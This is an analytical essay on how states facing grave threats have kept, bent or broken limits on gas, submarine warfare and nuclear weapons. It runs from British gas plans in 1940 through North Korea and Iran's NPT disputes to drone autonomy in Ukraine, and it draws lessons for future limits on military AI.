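Britain had also joined the Geneva Protocol, and at the start of the Second World War it exchanged pledges with Germany not to use gas first. On 27 May 1940 the cabinet discussed a military paper on Britain's position if France made a separate peace. The paper, reprinted in Air Power Review's *British Strategy in a Certain Eventuality*, correctly predicted that Italy would also join the war against Britain.

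On 15 June General Sir John Dill, the head of the army, proposed that aircraft spray gas on German troops as they landed, even if Germany had not used any. Soldiers crowded on a beach would be an ideal target, and aircraft could reach them quickly if the invasion came with little warning. Dill argued that Britain should not hesitate "at a time when our National existence is at stake".

Dill's colleagues objected. According to the Herald, the Director of Home Defence thought Britain would throw away the moral advantage of keeping its promises for "a minor tactical surprise" and would invite retaliation against a crowded island. Major General Henderson, on Dill's own staff, wrote that some people would begin to wonder "whether it really mattered which side won".

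Winston Churchill, the prime minister, supported Dill. In May he had told the cabinet that Britain had the right to do what it liked with its own territory, according to Trench Art's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War That Didn't Happen*. The protocol makes no exception for a country's own territory. On 30 June Churchill asked for faster gas production and for plans to drench any German foothold with gas. The air force assigned twelve squadrons to the task, and by May 1941 the plan also covered landings in neutral Ireland.

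Germany never invaded, so nobody knows whether Churchill would have ordered the use of gas. The episode is better evidence of Britain's willingness to break a treaty than of its restraint. With hindsight, the danger was smaller than British leaders feared. Cockburn, in *Churchill’s secret chemical war*, notes that most historians think an invasion would have failed even if Britain had not used gas, because the Royal Navy would have cut off the invaders' supplies.

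Churchill distinguished between using gas on German soldiers on British beaches and using it on civilians in Germany. In September 1940 he wrote that Britain "should never begin" gas attacks on civilians, though it had to be able to reply to them. In July 1944, however, he asked his military chiefs to study drenching German cities with gas if it was "life or death for us" or would shorten the war by a year. They advised that gas would not decide the war, and he gave up the idea, complaining that he could not fight "the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He had overridden similar objections in 1940. The main difference was probably that Britain feared invasion then and was winning in 1944.

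### Germany's unused nerve agents

Germany had the same obligations as Britain and, from 1942, much deadlier weapons. Its chemists discovered tabun in 1936 and the even more toxic sarin in 1938 while looking for insecticides, and a tabun factory opened in 1942. Von Hippel reports that the German air force eventually had half a million gas bombs.

In May 1943, with Soviet forces advancing, Hitler discussed chemical weapons with his armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the chemist Otto Ambros. Ambros warned the Allies could produce more of the older gases than Germany could. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said the Allies probably knew about tabun too and could make more of it than Germany, and Hitler did not order its use.

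Ambros was wrong, because the Allies had no nerve agents. Von Hippel suggests that Ambros may have noticed that American journals had stopped publishing related chemistry and inferred that the Allies had such weapons, when the censors were protecting research on the insecticide DDT. If so, his mistaken belief about the Allied arsenal helped prevent a breach.

The story may be unreliable because it comes from Speer's memoirs, as HistoryNet notes, and from Ambros's testimony at his own trial, and both men had reason to show that they had restrained Hitler. In the trial transcript reproduced by the French history site PHDN, Ambros also said that supporters of gas warfare approached him again through Speer in August 1944.

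Even in the last months of the war, the German high command was chiefly worried about giving the Allies an excuse to use gas. Legro writes that it moved chemical stocks away from the advancing armies and gave the stocks priority on scarce transport. After an accident at a depot on 18 April 1945 contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometres, the high command wanted to tell the Allies where the remaining stocks were, but Hitler refused. Legro also cites a historian who thinks that Hitler may have ordered gas attacks at the end and that his subordinates did not carry them out.

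Historians have suggested reasons why Germany did not use gas on the battlefield, which the University of Texas' *The Military Conflict* calls speculative. A gas attack had temporarily blinded Hitler in 1918. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, testified that the army depended on horses for transport, which made gas retaliation especially dangerous. German experts also thought that chemical warheads would add little to the V-2 rocket. Moral scruples cannot explain the decision, since Hitler's government was using gas to murder people in death camps.

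The earlier calculation implies that a leader who faces certain destruction should use a forbidden weapon if it has even a slight chance of saving him. Hitler's failure to use nerve agents does not fit this well. He may have thought they had no chance of saving the regime, or believed until very late that something else would save it. The calculation also treats the state as a single actor with nothing left to lose, but German officers could hope to survive the regime, and Allied bombers could reach millions of German civilians.

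### Fear of retaliation and lack of preparation

| Case | Could the enemy reply in kind? | Was the attacker prepared? | Attitude of its armed forces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, gas, 1915 | Yes, within five months | Partly | Sceptical | Used |
| Germany, submarines, 1917 | It was already blockading Germany | Yes | Navy strongly in favour | Used |
| United States, submarines, 1941 | Only to a limited extent | Poorly | Navy built around battleships | Used |
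| Iraq, gas, 1980s | Barely | Increasingly | Willing | Used |
| Britain, gas, 1940 | Yes | Partly | Divided | Planned, not used |
| Germany, nerve agents, 1943–45 | Yes, on a large scale | Large stocks, weak protection | Opposed | Not used |

Fear of retaliation accounts for most of the gas cases. Trench Art notes that Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and that Japan used gas in China but not against the Western powers. Like Iraq, they attacked opponents who could not reply in kind. Churchill wrote that the beaches of Normandy in 1944 had been the "greatest temptation ever offered" to the Germans, and that only fear of retaliation had stopped them from using gas there. In May 1942 he had publicly promised to answer a gas attack on the Soviet Union as if it were an attack on Britain.

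Ypres is the main exception, since Germany used gas against industrial powers that soon retaliated in kind. German commanders may have expected to gain more before that happened. Retaliation also explains less about submarines. In 1917 the main danger for Germany was that the United States would enter the war, and Holtzendorff persuaded himself that the Americans would arrive too late.

Lack of preparation is a weaker explanation. Churchill complained in 1940 that production was far too slow, but he still planned to use what Britain had. By 1944 the air force held more than 700,000 gas bombs and spray tanks and left them in storage. The United States began its submarine campaign even though its torpedoes often failed. A shortage of protective equipment may have mattered more than a shortage of weapons, because it made retaliation harder to bear.

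### Legro's account of military culture

Legro thinks that armed forces' own beliefs about the right way to fight shape how a country responds to accidents and ambiguous incidents. Officers treat an incident as an enemy breach and call for a response if the forbidden weapon suits their favoured way of fighting, and otherwise look for an innocent explanation.

He tests this on Britain and Germany in the Second World War. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Hitler had ordered his submarines to obey the rules because he wanted to avoid provoking Britain and America. But the U-boat service trained its captains to attack merchant shipping aggressively and had barely taught them how to search a ship. In December a British submarine met the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. The submarine surfaced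 and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft chased the submarine away. The British navy regarded submarine attacks on trade as a weapon for weaker powers and had not trained for them.

Both armies disliked gas, which slowed movement and brought civilian chemists into military affairs, and they tried hard to ignore provocations. When Polish troops used mustard gas at a bridge in 1939, the Germans assumed that the Polish high command had not authorised it. In July 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors concluded that perhaps one gas bomb had fallen, and took no action. In 1942 Britain ignored strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China because it feared attacks on India. It still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk.

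Legro counts seven cases, including two on the bombing of cities, and culture correctly predicts all of them. The best of the three rival theories, that all military organisations tend to escalate, correctly predicts three. This is weaker evidence for culture than it appears, because the cases come from only two countries in one war and Legro knew the outcomes when he described each service's culture. His article also covers only accidents and unwanted escalation, and he addresses deliberate decisions to break a limit in other work.

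Two deliberate decisions fit his account poorly. The head of the British army proposed using gas in 1940 although the army disliked it, and the US Navy, though built around battleships, adopted unrestricted submarine warfare in a single day. In both cases the danger or the opportunity was large enough to outweigh military culture. Culture may therefore matter most when the evidence of a breach is ambiguous, as it often would be under a limit on AI. An air force that already wanted autonomous targeting would be quick to treat a suspicious enemy drone as a violation.

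### Statistical studies of wartime rules

Single cases cannot show how often desperation leads states to break rules. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006) examines why states deliberately attacked civilians in wars between states from 1816 to 2003. Its data cover 100 wars and include estimates of civilian deaths for each party, according to Duck of Minerva's *Tallying Collateral Damage* (2009), but its analysis uses a separate yes-or-no measure of whether a government targeted civilians. Downes found that states are more likely to target civilians in long, costly wars of attrition, when they grow desperate to win and to save their own soldiers' lives, and when they intend to annex territory. His main example of desperation is the British blockade that Germany cited to justify its U-boat campaign.

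Democracies are little better than autocracies at resisting this pressure. Downes (2007) found in *Restraint or Propellant?* that democracies in wars of attrition kill about as many civilians as autocracies do, and perhaps more.

The 2006 results support the idea that desperation weakens restraint, but they don't measure what leaders believed about their country's survival. The study uses wars of attrition as a stand-in for desperation, but a government can fight one without fearing for its existence. Attacking civilians also isn't the same as defecting from an arms-control agreement, since many of the wars took place before any treaty clearly banned such attacks.

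*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examined all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and estimated how many civilians each side killed intentionally. It found no evidence that states which had ratified the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer, even when they were democracies or when both sides had ratified. The military situation mattered much more. States killed more civilians in wars of attrition, in campaigns against guerrillas, in long wars and when they had expansive aims. The results held without the two world wars.

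In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), Morrow rated how far each side in twentieth-century wars complied with the rules towards each enemy, on separate subjects such as gas, prisoners and civilians. When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, each side's conduct followed the other's more closely. Democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to comply with it, but ratification did not change how non-democracies behaved. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), Morrow argues that such rules work only if the parties can enforce them on each other, so each has to believe that compliance serves its own interest.

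The two studies' findings may differ partly because Valentino and colleagues examined only the treatment of civilians. Morrow found that compliance was lower on subjects where individual soldiers had more opportunity to break the rules. Thousands of soldiers have the opportunity to mistreat civilians, but a gas attack usually requires supplies and orders from above. If the same holds for AI, a government could comply with a cap on training runs more reliably than with a rule on drone software that any unit can change.

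Neither study isolates the effect of a treaty. Governments choose which treaties to ratify, and those that intend to comply may be more willing to join, which would make treaties look more effective than they are. But the political scientist Beth Simmons points out that states that never ratified a treaty may also adopt its rules, in which case comparing members with non-members would understate the treaty's influence.

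The timing of violations fits poorly with the desperation argument. *Order within Anarchy*, Morrow's later book, finds that they tend to occur early in a war. If desperation were the main cause, most should come late, after years of losses. The American order of 1941 suggests that some governments enter a war already intending to break the rules. But Germany waited nine months before using gas and two and a half years before the U-boat campaign of 1917, and Iraq turned to mustard gas on a large scale only after it had lost the initiative. Early violations may be more common, while desperation explains a smaller number of late ones.

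### Walzer's supreme emergency

Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that threatened governments are sometimes morally justified in breaking the rules of war. He called such a situation a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Churchill, and set two conditions for it. The danger must be imminent, and it must be exceptional, such as the enslavement or extermination of a people rather than an ordinary defeat.

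Walzer applied this to Britain's bombing of German cities. He thought the threat of a Nazi victory could excuse deliberate attacks on civilians while Britain fought alone and had no other way to strike at Germany. The excuse no longer held once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and Britain had other hopes of winning, but most of the bombing came after that. Walzer held that even in a true emergency, the leader who gives the order does wrong and bears the guilt. This differs from the legal plea of necessity, which can excuse the act altogether.

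None of the four breaches described above meets Walzer's conditions. Germany was fighting on foreign soil in 1915, and the German state survived its defeat in 1918. The United States was in no danger of conquest in 1941. Iraq came closer, but the war mainly threatened its regime, which had started it. Britain's 1940 plan comes closest, but it was aimed at invading soldiers, whom Walzer's theory already allows an army to kill. An argument that can excuse killing civilians would presumably also excuse gassing an invading army, although Walzer was not writing about promises between states.

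The main objection is that leaders judge their own emergencies. They have incomplete information and a strong interest in the answer, and nobody can overrule them in time. Dill and Churchill appear to have been sincere, but if most historians are right, Britain would not have needed the gas. Other leaders will confuse their own survival with their people's. Walzer himself warned that governments use talk of emergency to prepare people for brutality.

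Walzer's defenders can reply that an absolute rule would require a government to let its people be enslaved or killed when a forbidden act could save them, and that few governments would obey it. That is a serious reply to the moral objection, but it does not help a rival decide whether to trust a treaty. The rival needs to know when the other government will consider itself in an emergency, and Walzer's conditions leave that decision to that government. Saddam Hussein could have claimed to meet Walzer's conditions in 1984, when Iranian troops were attacking towards Basra.

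## Nuclear commitments under threat of attack

The rules on gas and submarines mainly restrict how states fight, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts what most of its members may build even in peacetime. These members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, even though such weapons might protect them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear programmes, which use much of the same equipment as weapons programmes. A member that believes its survival is at stake can stay and comply, build a bomb in secret, or lawfully withdraw on three months' notice.

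### North Korea from membership to its first test

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, largely because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition for supplying power reactors. The treaty required it to conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA within 18 months, but it took until 1992, partly because it objected to American nuclear weapons in South Korea. The United States withdrew those weapons in 1991.

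In its first declaration, North Korea reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium from reactor fuel on one occasion, in 1990. Samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested it had done so several times, so it could have had more plutonium than it declared. American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre that appeared to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea called them military sites and refused.

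On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, citing a large American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's alleged bias. American officials agreed to talks, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended its notice. The joint statement from those talks included assurances against the threat and use of force.

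The dispute escalated again in 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon. After former President Jimmy Carter intervened, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework that October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the United States promised to arrange two power reactors, plus 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

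That arrangement held for eight years. In October 2002 American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme, which North Korea then denied. The oil shipments stopped, and in December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying that only one day of the 1993 notice period remained. Other members never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and some UN documents still describe North Korea's status as uncertain, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

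North Korea had reasons to be afraid. The Soviet Union, its main protector, recognised South Korea in 1990 and collapsed the next year. In January 2002 President George W. Bush put North Korea in an "axis of evil" with Iraq and Iran, and a year later American troops were gathering to invade Iraq.

But none of this explains why North Korea started up a plutonium-producing reactor in 1986 and was building a large plant to separate plutonium soon afterwards. It also secured Pakistani help with enrichment in the 1990s, while the 1994 Agreed Framework was in force and before Bush took office. This long preparation explains why North Korea was able to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it was already close to having a bomb, but fear and the collapse of the Agreed Framework better explain the timing. An older fear may also have motivated the preparation, because American nuclear weapons had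 been in South Korea since 1958.

North Korea also had protection before it had nuclear weapons. Its artillery could hit Seoul, so bombing the nuclear complex at Yongbyon would have risked a terrible war. Few other states could count on surviving the years between leaving the treaty and testing a weapon.

### Two attacks on Iran

Iran ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. According to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*, an analysis from the Israeli security institute INSS, Iran's revolutionary government revived the nuclear programme in the mid-1980s, during the war in which Iraq used gas against Iranian troops. Late in that war, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards wrote that Iran could not win without more resources, including nuclear weapons. The IAEA and Western governments believe that Iran ran an organised weapons programme until 2003. Iran has always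 said that its programme is peaceful.

INSS estimates that by June 2025 Iran could have enriched uranium to weapons grade in under two weeks and was probably a few months from a first weapon. INSS thinks the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, held back because he feared war with Israel and the United States.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, after Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites there on 22 June. The IAEA then withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that no state may suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances. This chronology comes from an IAEA report, the text of which was published by the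 Iranian news site Tabnak.

Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites under a deal signed in Cairo in September 2025. But European governments had already triggered the return of UN sanctions. These took effect later that month, and Iran stopped carrying out the deal, as Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports. In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026).

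On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei. The heaviest fighting eased in April, but an American naval blockade and intermittent attacks continued in early December, according to Infobae's *El canciller iraní reconoció que en su país “existe un debate”* (2026). A memorandum between Washington and Tehran briefly seemed likely to reopen the nuclear sites to inspectors. Grossi said in June that it required Iran to give his inspectors access, but Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

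On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years. Russia and China, which can veto any sanctions, voted against it (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the move "an exercise in futility" (Khaleej Times, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'*, 2026). The previous referral, in 2006, led to several rounds of UN sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

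### What inspectors no longer know

Before June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian sites almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency, in its report of 13 November 2026, said it could not establish the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. With further enrichment, that would be enough for about ten weapons. The agency also did not know exactly where a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan was. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began.

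The report shows how little outsiders know, but it isn't evidence that Iran is building a bomb. A government building one would hide its uranium, but so would a government that wasn't, if it expected inspections to be followed by bombing. Iran faces a trade-off similar to the one Coe and Vaynman found in Iraq, where the access needed to prove compliance also exposed the regime to attack. The United States has made this worse by offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the offer might turn inspectors into spies, and Grossi had to promise that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

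Iran argues that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, added in late November that the IAEA could not demand access to bombed sites unless it condemned the bombing, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspecting ruined buildings under threat of attack is difficult, but this is a weaker excuse for failing to report where the uranium is, since that requires no visit from inspectors.

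Iran was still a member of the treaty on 5 December 2026, when its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, spoke at a conference in Doha. He said Iran had not changed its nuclear doctrine and was not considering withdrawal, according to ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026). But he also said that membership had not protected Iran's facilities, and that whether to change the doctrine was a legitimate question.

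### The withdrawal bills

Iranian members of parliament have repeatedly proposed leaving the NPT. In late March 2026, one of them submitted a fast-track bill to withdraw and to repeal the law on Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, though parliament had not met since the war began, according to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026). Another bill followed the September referral and needed the speaker's approval before any debate, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* from Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Hezbollah. By October, a member of the parliamentary security committee had counted ten such bills.

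Support for reconsidering Iran's membership in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) extends beyond parliament. Azernews' *Is Iran preparing to leave NPT or using nuclear ambiguity* reported that the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, raised the question on 12 November. But the decision belongs to the state's leadership. The chairman of parliament's security committee said on 23 November that parliament would urgently pass a withdrawal law once the leadership had decided, which would give officials legal cover, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg.

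Advocates of withdrawal say the treaty has "neither protected our country from attacks by nuclear powers" nor prevented further strikes, in the words of one lawmaker quoted in Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. Some point out that the rulers of Iraq and Libya fell without nuclear weapons, while North Korea's ruler has them and remains in power. Iran is an imperfect test of whether compliance protects a state, because the IAEA's board had found it non-compliant before the first attack. Still, other governments will notice that its enemies attacked while inspectors were working in the country.

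### Why a state attacked twice might stay in

Withdrawing from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would give Iran little freedom that it hasn't already taken. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst at LUISS University in Rome, told DW that Iran can remain a member, restrict inspections and leave others unsure of its intentions. Leaving would turn a dispute about compliance into an open declaration of intent.

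Announcing Iran's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would start a three-month notice period, during which Israel and the United States could strike first. Before either attack, a former chairman of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that every country that got the bomb did so in secret, and that a Middle Eastern country that openly sought one would become a target, according to the Stimson Center's *Iranians debate whether it's time to develop nuclear weapons*.

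A nuclear programme may make a state less safe before it makes it safer, whereas the earlier hazard calculations assumed that a breach makes a state safer at once. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance each year of an attack that would destroy the regime. If it stays in the treaty, its chance of surviving five years is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If it leaves, it faces one dangerous year without a weapon and then a 1 per cent risk in each of the next four. Leaving is safer over the five years if the risk in the first year is below about 39 per cent.

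If the bombing convinces the government that staying in the treaty carries a risk of 20 per cent a year, its chance of surviving five years there drops to 33 per cent, and it would accept a risk of up to 66 per cent in the dangerous year. Attacks can therefore make a bomb look more necessary. But they also show that the enemy can find and hit a programme before it succeeds, which raises the risk of the dangerous year. It is unclear which effect is stronger in Tehran, and the Iranian debate seems to centre on that question.

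Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, emphasises the second effect. According to an article that Tabnak translated, he argues that leaving to build a bomb could expose Iran to more attacks before it had a credible deterrent, and that Iran would lose legal and diplomatic protection. Some of that protection comes from Russia and China, which Araghchi has said both oppose a change in Iran's nuclear doctrine (Gulf News, *China and Russia oppose change to Iran's nuclear doctrine*, 2026). Russia is also still involved in Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and withdrawal could endanger that cooperation.

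Iran may also have found a non-nuclear deterrent. INSS reports a growing view in Tehran that control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, is a more valuable strategic asset than the nuclear option. A government that can deter its enemies by other means has less need of nuclear weapons, although closing an international strait would also be hard to justify legally.

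### The threat to leave as leverage

Iran can gain more by threatening to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty than by leaving it, because it can repeat the threat and still accept a deal. Before the first attack, Kwong (2025) argued in *Bargaining Short of the Bomb* that Iran was running out of ways to win relief from sanctions and might regard the threat of withdrawal as one of its strongest remaining sources of leverage. Other governments would make some concessions to prevent an exit that would end inspections and might lead Saudi Arabia to seek a bomb too.

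North Korea offers an encouraging precedent for states considering withdrawal from an arms-control agreement. Its 1993 notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty led the United States to negotiate, and within 19 months North Korea had a promise of two reactors and years of free oil.

The bills help make the Iranian threat believable because they let the leadership point to pressure at home while keeping the decision for itself. But a threat has to be frightening enough to win concessions without being so frightening that it invites an attack. Kwong thought Iran had already misjudged this when it expanded enrichment to gain bargaining power and convinced other governments that it might really want a bomb. The threat has achieved little so far. The day before the IAEA's November report, President Trump suggested that he didn't need a deal with Iran.

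### South Korea and Taiwan

American allies have also worked on nuclear weapons, mostly when they doubted that the United States would protect them. In 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that Asian allies should supply most of the troops for their own defence. By 1971 the United States had withdrawn one of its two infantry divisions from South Korea, about 20,000 soldiers, over the objections of President Park Chung-hee. Park started a secret nuclear weapons programme and arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France.

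South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until April 1975, under American and Canadian pressure, so most of this early work came before the treaty fully bound it. Washington then threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor and to reconsider the whole security relationship. Park cancelled the French plant in January 1976. South Korean interest revived when President Carter planned to withdraw the remaining ground troops, and faded after Carter shelved the plan in 1979. Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, needed American support for his own rule and shut down what was left of the program.

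South Korea disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had continued some nuclear work without telling the IAEA, separating a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriching about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer the matter to the Security Council.

Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. It ratified the NPT in 1970 and in 1973 started up a Canadian-supplied research reactor of the type India used to make plutonium for its 1974 test. In 1976 and 1977, after signs of secret plutonium work, the United States made Taiwan promise to stop the work and dismantle equipment.

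The work resumed in the 1980s, after the United States had recognised the government in Beijing and ended its defence treaty with Taiwan. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy head of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Within weeks American officials forced Taiwan to shut the reactor down.

South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States for arms and for help with nuclear power, so losing American support could have put them in more danger than giving up the bomb. American pressure worked better in South Korea, where American troops stayed. In Taiwan, American promises had become much vaguer, and the work on a bomb ended only with the help of a spy near the top of the programme.

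### American waivers for Pakistan

The United States has been much less strict when it needed the offender's help. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so its nuclear programme did not violate it. But in 1976 and 1977 Congress passed the Symington and Glenn amendments, which barred most aid to countries that acquired enrichment or plutonium-separation technology without full inspections. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid to Pakistan over its secret enrichment plant.

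Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Pakistan became the main route for arming the Afghan resistance, and American policy reversed within weeks.

| Date | What the United States did | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1980 | Carter offered aid, which Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts" | $400 million |
| 1981 | The Reagan administration agreed a larger package, and Congress allowed a six-year waiver of the Symington Amendment | $3.2 billion over six years |
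| 1985 | The Pressler Amendment made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device | – |
| 1987–88 | Congress renewed the waiver, and Reagan also waived a ban on aid to countries that smuggled nuclear goods from the United States | $4.02 billion over six years |
| October 1990 | President George H. W. Bush declined to certify, and most aid stopped | More than $500 million a year |

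American presidents kept certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device while US intelligence watched it assemble the means to make one. The last certification came in October 1989, eight months after Soviet troops finished leaving Afghanistan. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

Congress authorised the waivers, and they did not break the NPT, which does not oblige members to punish anyone. But the United States did abandon its own enforcement policy. Its survival was not under threat, yet a large but ordinary strategic interest was enough for it to set the penalties aside for a decade. A government planning to break an AI agreement might reasonably ask whether the states that would punish it will soon need its help with something else.

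### Whether the treaty changes behaviour

Most NPT members have never tried to build a bomb, perhaps because they never wanted one. Suppose 80 countries like treaties and each has a 2 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme, while 20 others dislike treaties and each has a 20 per cent chance. If the first group joins and the second stays out, the treaty will appear to prevent nine programmes in ten even if it has no effect.

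In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu address this problem. They use each country's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it is to accept such commitments, then compare NPT members with non-members that have similar inclinations and circumstances. In the example above, this would mean finding treaty-friendly countries that happened to stay out. If these also had a 2 per cent chance of starting a programme, the treaty's apparent effect would vanish. In the real data, ratification was still associated with a substantially lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

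This is much better evidence than a count of members, but a country that readily joins treaties may still want the bomb. India has joined many treaties but refused this one to keep its nuclear option. Under this method, such a country's nuclear ambition could look like an effect of not belonging to the treaty. Almost every state has now joined, which also leaves few outsiders for comparison.

American pressure may account for part of the effect. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that since the laws of the late 1970s, the threat of sanctions has worked mainly by deterring countries that depend on the United States from starting a nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions look ineffective because the countries that start one anyway are those with the least to lose from them. The United States weakened the threat by waiving sanctions on Pakistan,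 but this doesn't refute Miller's argument, because Pakistan's programme was already under way.

Fuhrmann and Lupu also estimate the treaty's average effect across all members, which may differ from its effect on the few that expect an attack.

### How often threatened members left, cheated or stayed

Eight members with a serious enemy show the range of responses.

| Member | Main danger | Response |
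|---|---|---|
| North Korea | The United States, after losing Soviet protection | Cheated, then left in 2003 |
| Iraq | Iran, Israel and later the United States | Ran a secret programme until 1991, stayed in |
| Libya | The United States | Ran a secret programme until 2003, stayed in |
| Syria | Israel | Very probably built a secret reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007, stayed in |
| Iran | Iraq, then Israel and the United States | Hid nuclear work and now blocks inspections, still in |
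| Taiwan | China | Did secret weapons work until 1988, stayed in |
| South Korea | North Korea | Mostly stopped by the time it was fully bound, small undeclared experiments later, stayed in |
| Ukraine | Russia | No known weapons programme, stayed in |

One of the eight states left the treaty. Seven, including the one that left, broke its rules at some point, although South Korea's breaches as a full member were small. Only Ukraine has no known nuclear weapons programme or serious breach, despite suffering a full-scale invasion.

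The list exaggerates how often danger leads to cheating, because most of these countries were included because they had a weapons programme. Kuwait was invaded in 1990 and Georgia in 2008, and both stayed in the treaty without seeking a bomb. Any undiscovered programme would bias the count in the other direction.

Threatened members have been far more likely to cheat from inside the NPT than to leave it. A state that leaves without a finished weapon announces its plans while it is still vulnerable. Five states left the Mine Ban Treaty within months, but they had no reason to expect an attack for leaving, and mines are quick to make. Bombing a state before it has a nuclear weapon doesn't reliably end its interest in getting one. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor turned a drifting nuclear effort into a determined secret one. Iraq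 remained in the NPT throughout, and inspectors did not uncover the programme until after Iraq had lost a war ten years later.

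## Pressure on limits to military AI in current wars

No binding treaty specifically limits military AI. The ordinary laws of war still cover attacks that use AI, but the rules on how much a person must decide come from national policies, suppliers' contracts and political statements, such as the American and Chinese statements on human control. Current wars can therefore show how much pressure such limits come under, but not how a state would treat a binding promise to its enemy.

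### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine send video by radio to a pilot, who steers them into the target. Jamming works best near the target, where the drone flies low and the enemy has placed its jammers, so the pilot often loses the video in the last few hundred metres.

Developers on both sides responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target while the picture is still clear, and a small computer on the drone tracks it and steers the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the middle of those ranges, an army that switched the software off would lose four-fifths of its hits. Developers and soldiers have reason to praise the software,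 so the true gain may be smaller.

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target but can no longer call off the attack once the link fails. A military using it under this kind of jamming could therefore still comply with a rule that a person must pick every target, but not with a rule that a person must be able to stop the drone until impact.

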